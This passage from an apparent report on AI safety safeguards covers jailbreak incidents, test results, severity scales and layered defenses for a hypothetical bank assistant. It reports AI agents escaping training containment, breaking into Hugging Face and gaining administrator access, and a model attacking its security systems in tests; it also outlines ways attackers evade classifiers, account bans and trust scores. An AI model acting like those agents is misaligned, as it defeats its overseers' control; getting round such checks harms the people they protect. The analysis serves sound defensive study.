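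There is a reasonable case for the order, though the government may have reasoned differently. Only the safeguards separated the public model from one that Anthropic considered exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands, and researchers had gotten past them within three days. Their report described what they had obtained, but the technique may have been capable of more. If the government had waited for a full investigation, anyone else who found the technique could have used it in the meantime.

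Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the finding was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that new releases across the industry would essentially stop if every developer had to withdraw a model over a finding like this. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, but said this order didn't meet that standard.

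Anthropic's later tests support its claim about the harm. Eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it names the models. If the result is right, the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new.

The tests show less about how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic describes the behavior as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but it also classifies exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Code that demonstrates a simple, known flaw may be far from a usable weapon, but the classifiers still missed an output close to one they were supposed to block. The comparison also doesn't show what a more determined attacker could have gotten with the same technique.

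Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This suggests the bypass didn't reflect a general failure of the safeguards, although CAISI's assessment is public only through Anthropic's account.

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but the claim is disputed. Anthropic doesn't mention him in its posts on the suspension. In the June 30 post, the company says all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor, but it doesn't address the details of his claim.

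### A stricter classifier

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in the report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

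The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh the extra false alarms against the benefit. The 99% figure applies to a known technique, which an adaptive attacker would change.

The fallback makes the new classifier's benefit less clear. When the classifier blocks a request, the software sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. Someone using the reported technique may therefore get much the same result from the older model, unless its own safeguards stop them. The classifier would matter more if the technique also worked on harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability makes a difference. Programmers seem to be putting up with more false alarms to block the outputs in Amazon's report, which many other models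 also provide.

### Who gets the less restricted model

Authorization controls can't evaluate what a model writes, but they can restrict who uses a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to organizations it has vetted, and software can check whether an account belongs to one of them before the conversation begins. The GTG-1002 hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms, but making that claim to Fable 5 would not have given them access to Mythos 5.

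Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk security work differs from an attack in who is doing it and under what authorization. A classifier can't determine either from the text of a request, so Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block high-risk security work for everyone. On a model for vetted organizations, someone has already checked at least the user's identity.

OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals more help with defensive work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that individuals verify their identity and organizations apply for their teams. Members must turn on extra account security or lose access to the models most capable in cybersecurity. This makes sense because a stolen account with fewer restrictions is worth more to a criminal. OpenAI keeps monitoring in place and still blocks the highest-risk kinds of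 help.

The June 12 order was also an authorization rule, since it made access depend on nationality. Enforcing it required reliable information about each user's nationality, which Anthropic didn't have, so the only way to comply at once was to deny everyone access. Mythos 5 came back sooner for some users, after the government approved access for a set of US organizations on June 26. A list of approved organizations is much easier to enforce than a nationality rule.

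Vetting doesn't remove the need for classifiers. The bank's security team might qualify for Mythos 5, but a freelance programmer checking his own website may have only Fable 5, where the classifier must classify his questions by their text alone.

### FAR.AI's tests of four leading models

In July 2026, the nonprofit research organization FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of the safeguards on Fable 5 and three competing models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

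The attacks covered five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one subject. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it for any subject where it worked on fewer than half. The remaining attacks had to pass a second round of 24 requests before the researchers tried them on the full set.

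| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 worked as universal jailbreaks in at least one subject, although he hadn't tailored them to any particular model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok at $24. Yet none of the expert's attacks was universal for biological threats, down from ten on the earlier Grok 4.3, so a model's protection can vary widely by subject.

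The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The success counts are probably too low, because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, compared with human judgments of 600 responses.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did better, but finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks doesn't mean none exist. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working combinations.

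The researchers also left out attacks such as GCG, which search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target. They tested ordinary chat, without tools or long agent tasks, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The tests took place in the week of July 13, after Fable 5's return, so they don't show how the June version would have performed. The researchers also found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, which handled Fable 5's blocked requests.

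*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security across the industry depends heavily on the most poorly defended leading model, because an attacker blocked by one model can try another. The argument is most convincing when the second model is about as capable as the first. If Fable 5's underlying model can find flaws that no other public model can, its safeguards still protect a capability that attackers can't get from Grok.

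### The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute had much more success against OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6, the family that includes Sol. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the release in July, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agent tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

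The institute's testers had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. Ordinary attackers lack this information and would have to guess much of it, so a jailbreak that took the institute hours might take them far longer.

Access probably doesn't fully explain why the institute's result differed from FAR.AI's. The institute's experts could adapt their attacks to what they learned, while FAR.AI ran a fixed set. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found one that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

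OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end A100 processor. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's competence. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues studied had made Claude Opus 4 much less competent. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. Like Anthropic's 99%, that final figure covers an attack the company already knew about.

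The institute had also tested Fable 5, and Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. But Anthropic doesn't say how much access the testers had, so we can't tell from these results whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has the stronger safeguards.

More measurements are becoming available from independent testers. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

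### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity, and the industry had no common way to measure it. After the model returned, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers no new ability, reviewers stop scoring and rate it CJS-0.

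Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft framework with four similar scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what the lowest and highest scores mean:

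| Score | 0 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
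| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, elevated access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

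Tom's Hardware calls the draft strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal but couldn't confirm that one came from the other. A connection is likely, because Anthropic helped found the Forum and had said in June that it was drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, two of which are also founding members.

If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would start at CJS-0, however easy it was to use, so the scale the company proposed supports its own side of the dispute. The principle is sensible, though, because developers can't treat every bypass as an emergency, and reviewers could raise the level if they thought the technique might lead to something worse. But a score depends on careful comparisons with other tools. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, while the order came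 three days after release.

The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably score high on capability gain and scope, since they covered several kinds of task and appeared to preserve the model's ability. They would probably score low on ease of discovery because the testers had elevated access, but that score could rise quickly if someone posted a working jailbreak online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to developers. Anthropic has opened a reporting program for Fable 5 on HackerOne.

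Because a jailbreak is scored by how much it adds to existing tools, one company's weak safeguards can also lower the scores of jailbreaks of other companies' models. If anyone can get a certain kind of attack from a poorly defended model, a jailbreak that gets the same attack from Fable 5 adds nothing and scores zero. The score fairly measures the extra harm from the Fable 5 jailbreak, but a low score may only mean that the same help is easy to get elsewhere.

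## One bank assistant with every layer in place

Suppose the bank runs all of these defenses at once. It chooses a model trained to refuse fraud and adds instructions describing the assistant's purpose. A guardrail classifier checks each conversation together with the reply against rules that forbid messages impersonating the bank. A moderation model scores each message, and staff review the accounts that trigger the most alarms. AgentCap controls the tools, with a policy that limits each session to one customer's accounts.

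Developers already combine defenses in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and detection outside the live conversation as the layers that protect GPT-6 Astra, a model with exceptional hacking ability, against misuse for cyberattacks.

The bank may start with weaker protection than the developer's own chat site. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface (API) without them. A bank that uses the API has to write its own safety instructions.

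### Three attacks and five layers

Moderation has two rows here because scoring a message and reviewing an account use different evidence.

| Layer | Input | Suffix | Gradual persuasion | Role-play | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety training | The conversation | Stops some, though the suffix targets refusal directly | Stops open requests, but the last message may look harmless | Stops familiar personas more easily than a plausible job | Anything the attacker can get the model to write or propose |
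| Guardrail classifier | The conversation and the reply | Can block the reply, which is often plainly harmful | Can block the reply if it reads the earlier turns | Can block a fraud script in a story, but not reliably detect a false job | Disguised replies, and subjects outside its rules |
| Message scoring | One message | Can flag the request, which the suffix leaves unchanged | Stops little, because each message scores low | Can flag openly harmful wording | Requests that are harmful only in context |
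| Account review | Records of many conversations | Can find repeated failures | Can find refused messages that the customer edited, if the bank keeps them | Can find one story repeated across many chats | Early successes, and attackers who practice elsewhere |
| Authorization | The tool call, its arguments and their sources | Denies calls outside the policy | Denies calls outside the policy | Denies calls outside the policy | All text, and any payment the policy permits |

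The authorization row is the same for every attack because the policy engine doesn't read the conversation. The other layers' results depend heavily on how the attacker words the request and how much of the conversation each layer receives. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and concluded that many systems look safer in single-message tests than in realistic sessions. The bank should therefore test its whole stack with long conversations.

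Role-play also remains a problem for new models. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reads the Opus 5 system card as showing that the model is more susceptible to requests presented as fiction, role-play or mock-ups.

### The fraud message

Only the first four layers can help stop a customer from getting a message that impersonates the bank's fraud department. The classifier is probably the most useful of these, because it can recognize the finished message whichever attack produced it.

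Checking a whole reply before the customer reads any of it would delay honest customers too. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes a compromise. When a particular user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay replies to that user while it runs extra checks. If a reply fails, the user receives none of it.

More layers also take more time and computing. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, found that stronger protection consistently took more of both, and that no defense strategy did well on scalability, resistance to attack, cost and coverage together.

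### The payment

If the customer wants to pay for stolen card details, the result depends on what he tells the assistant. If he says what the payment is for, the model may refuse, or the classifier may stop the exchange before the model proposes a payment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it is working as an agent and someone asks it to help commit fraud.

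The bank shouldn't assume that a model's refusals in chat carry over to its tool calls. Shahriar and colleagues cite several studies in which putting a model inside an agent made it much more vulnerable.

A careful customer would just give the account number and the amount. He doesn't need a jailbreak, because his request is identical to an honest one and there is no basis for any of the five layers to block it. The bank's ordinary payment monitoring might still recognize the recipient's account, and a spending ceiling like ScopeGate's would limit the loss.

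A higher transfer limit is still out of his reach if the policy doesn't grant it, whatever the other layers do.

### Two filters that each miss 5%

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the learned layers can add to one another. The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose safety training and the classifier each miss 5% of attacks on the bank's assistant. If their errors are independent, the classifier misses 5% of the attacks that got past safety training, so the share that gets past both is

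0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the classifier adds nothing, and 5% still get through. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their errors:

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

A correlation of only 0.2 gives 1.2%, nearly five times the rate for independent errors.

How often the model and the classifier fail together probably depends on the attack. An adversarial suffix targets the model's refusal, while the classifier can judge the answer, so the two may fail for different reasons. A false job title is worse for the bank because neither the model nor the classifier can check who is typing. Cunningham and colleagues found that detectors using different signals made more independent errors, but no signal inside the model can show whether a customer works in compliance.

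Attackers can also combine an attack designed for a model with one designed for its guard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which this combination got past both.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* shows how much the benefit of a second layer depends on its quality. An adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. These tests cover prompt injection, so the bank can't assume the same gains against a customer attempting a jailbreak.

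### A thousand tries

If 0.25% of attempts succeed and each one is independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92%. The attacker reaches even odds after 277 tries. If the two filters fail on the same attacks, so that 5% of tries succeed, he needs only 14.

Real tries are usually less independent than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) report results from tests by Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface without added safeguards. The last column shows what the single-try rate would imply if every try were independent.

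| Model | One try | Several tries | If tries were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

The gap arises because a single-try rate averages easy and hard cases. After 50 failures, an attacker has probably picked a hard case, and 50 more tries may not help much. If he learns nothing from his failures, the 92% calculated by treating tries as independent would be the highest possible result for that average rate, but an attacker who adapts may do better.

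Added safeguards also helped less against repeated attempts than the bank might hope. With them on, attackers allowed up to 200 tries against Opus 4.6 still succeeded 57.1% of the time.

### Closing the account

Account review makes failed attempts costly. Suppose each failed try has a 10% chance of getting the account closed, and the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or loses his only account. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, c the chance that a failure closes the account, and s his overall chance of success. He either succeeds at once, or fails, keeps the account and faces the same odds again:

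s = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)s

Solving for s gives

s = p / (p + c(1 − p))

With p at 0.0025 and c at 0.1, the result is 0.0025 / 0.10225, or about 2.4%. The account lasts about ten tries on average, so the attacker rarely gets near 1,000.

This is much better than 92%, but it holds only if he can't get another account. With 28 accounts, his chance of at least one success rises to about 50%, and with 100 it is about 92% again.

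Some attackers can get far more than 100. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. The services that sold them access replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Many of the requests looked harmless individually, but Anthropic could recognize the campaigns by comparing requests across accounts.

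Bank accounts should be harder to replace, because banks check customers' identities. Criminals can use stolen identities, but those cost money and leave records.

The attacker can also weaken account closure by practicing on another system. He can download an open-weight model, and perhaps an open classifier, and fail thousands of times without the bank recording anything. If practice raises his chance per try on the bank's assistant to 2%, his overall chance with one account rises from 2.4% to 17%. At 20% per try, it is 71%. How much he gains depends on how well the attack transfers. If the bank runs the same open model he practiced on, it may have only one or two failed attempts to review.

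The bank's model supplier may close accounts too. OpenAI lets an operator attach a stable, anonymous identifier to each customer's requests and can block that identifier after a clear violation. It tells operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Without identifiers, a persistent attacker could shut down the assistant for every customer, because OpenAI can cut off an operator after repeated high-risk requests, usually with a warning and seven days' wait first. But OpenAI describes blocking identifiers only for suspicious biological or chemical activity, so the bank can't rely on this system to find fraud.

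Closing accounts could also harm honest customers. If the filters wrongly block 500 of every million honest messages, and the bank treats each block as a failed attack with a 10% chance of account closure, up to 50 honest customers would lose their accounts per million messages. Removing a customer's access to the assistant would protect it just as well and do much less harm than closing their bank account.

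### Feeding alarms into AgentCap

AgentCap has a gentler response than closing an account. It updates the agent's trust score t, which starts at 0.8 by default, after every outcome:

after an anomaly: t′ = 0.7t

after a normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)

Three anomalies in a row therefore take the score from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. Under the default settings, the agent loses permission after the second anomaly for any action that changes something, and after the third, AgentCap revokes all its permissions and puts it in a sandbox.

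An anomaly is a call that the policy engine denies or a completed call that the surrounding software labels anomalous. If the customer repeatedly gets the assistant to request a higher transfer limit, AgentCap soon takes away the assistant's other powers too. As Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note, an attacker who probes the policy for gaps leaves a record of every denial. The bank's reviewers could use that record to find the attacker.

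In the researchers' tests, reducing the score by 10% per anomaly delayed the sandbox until the tenth anomaly, while a 70% reduction triggered it after the first. An agent that started at 0.9 instead of 0.8 was sandboxed one anomaly later. A patient attacker might delay the sandbox by first having the assistant perform many harmless balance checks, since each normal outcome raises the score.

The bank also has to decide whose behavior the score describes. If every customer shares one agent, a single attacker can disable payments for everyone. If each new chat creates a new agent with a score of 0.8, an attacker can reset his score by opening another chat. The bank would probably need one lasting score per customer.

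Refused requests for text don't count as anomalies. A customer could ask for the fraud message 1,000 times without lowering the score, because the requests never trigger a tool call. To defend against Crescendo, the bank might extend AgentCap so that flags from the conversation classifier also lower the score.

The cost to honest customers would depend on how often the classifier raised false alarms. Suppose 1% of an honest customer's outcomes are false flags and the rest are normal. In the long run, the average score has to satisfy

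t = 0.99 × [t + 0.01(1 − t)] + 0.01 × 0.7t

which gives about 0.77. The sample banking rule requires 0.8 for a payment, so this customer would often be unable to pay anyone through the assistant. The bank could make flags count for less than denied calls. If each flag reduced the score by 10% and payments required only 0.5, an agent starting at 0.8 would lose payments at the fifth consecutive flag. The attacker would then have more tries as well.

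When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and monitoring covers more context. These measures can block harmful text, which removing AgentCap permissions can't do. OpenAI acknowledges that the extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear related to security.

### Trust the rules or improve the model?

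Researchers disagree about which layer the bank should depend on most. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and places policy enforcement at the action boundary, where the agent reaches files, networks and other protected resources. The rules have to hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own misaligned goals. The paper doesn't count a forbidden action as a security violation if the system blocks it before it runs, even if an attacker had complete control of the model.

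Others put more weight on making the model robust, and the evidence for that approach has improved quickly. Schneier reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

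Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI relies on the model alone. But OpenAI writes that monitoring can't replace good alignment as models become more capable, and it wants future models to behave well enough that its monitors never have to intervene.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that agents need system-level controls even with robust models and learned filters. It accepts that those models and filters can greatly reduce successful attacks and that system-level controls have drawbacks. But instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user has authorized. A model's behavior can also vary between runs, and even when it doesn't, an attacker can change the input until the model makes a mistake. An independent check applies the same policy every time.

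*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues, as David C does, that training can't guarantee a separation between commands and data. It adds that any label marking the difference is itself text that an attacker can imitate, so even a perfectly aligned model would lack reliable information about where its instructions came from.

This is a good argument against claiming a guarantee, but it shows only that the probability of failure is above zero. For a bank, the size of that probability matters. If 1,000 malicious invoices each had a 0.2% chance of causing a small payment, the bank would expect two losses, which it might refund. The same rate would be much harder to accept if one success could expose every customer's records. Bhattarai and Vu make this point about a 5% success rate when a single attack can steal credentials.

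The rules can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for a routine network test. Attackers could use that test to leak secrets from the user's computer.

The paper also objects that a sufficiently capable model will find such gaps itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents did this without direction from an outside attacker, during internal training and evaluation with some of the usual model safeguards turned off. They used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between supposedly separate runs and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

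*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment had specific, familiar flaws. The package service could make network requests that the agents couldn't make directly, and it gave them a shared place to write messages. The paper concludes that these flaws don't prove containment can't work. That is true, but naming the missing rule after an incident is always easier than finding the gap beforehand. The paper also says that such systems are hard to build and check, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services. A bank assistant with a dozen narrow tools should be easier to contain than an agent that can run any program.

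The paper also argues that explicit rules are easier to improve because people can read the reason for a decision and check the policy against a specification. Tightening a rule also keeps its earlier protections, which retraining a model does not guarantee. If the bank lowers its payment ceiling from $1,000 to $500, every payment that exceeded the old ceiling also exceeds the new one.

OpenAI's response to the same incident supports the other side. It built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the tests after a known failure, so the result may not carry over to new situations. Still, a model that doesn't look for security gaps is much easier to contain. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its training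 systems.

### What each approach leaves uncovered

Supporters of system-level security are fairly open about its limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* restricts its position to the action boundary. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software that enforces policy on an agent's tools, excludes general jailbreak resistance from its goals. Bhattarai and Vu say that someone with permission to send email can still send harmful content, and they expect alignment research to help with such harm.

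If the bank relied on only one approach, these risks would remain:

| What the customer wants | Authorization rules alone | A robust model alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message impersonating the bank | Uncovered | The model usually refuses, but some attacks may work |
| A payment for stolen card details, with the purpose stated | Uncovered if the recipient and amount are permitted | The model usually refuses, but some attacks may work |
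| The same payment, with no purpose stated | Uncovered if the recipient and amount are permitted | Uncovered |
| A higher transfer limit | Denied if the policy and code are correct | The model may believe a false claim of authority |

The bank could give the model verified information about the customer's role to reduce the risk from false claims of authority. But if the model decides whether to act on that information, an attacker can still try to change its decision. Putting the verified role into the authorization policy would be safer because the model wouldn't need to assess the claim.
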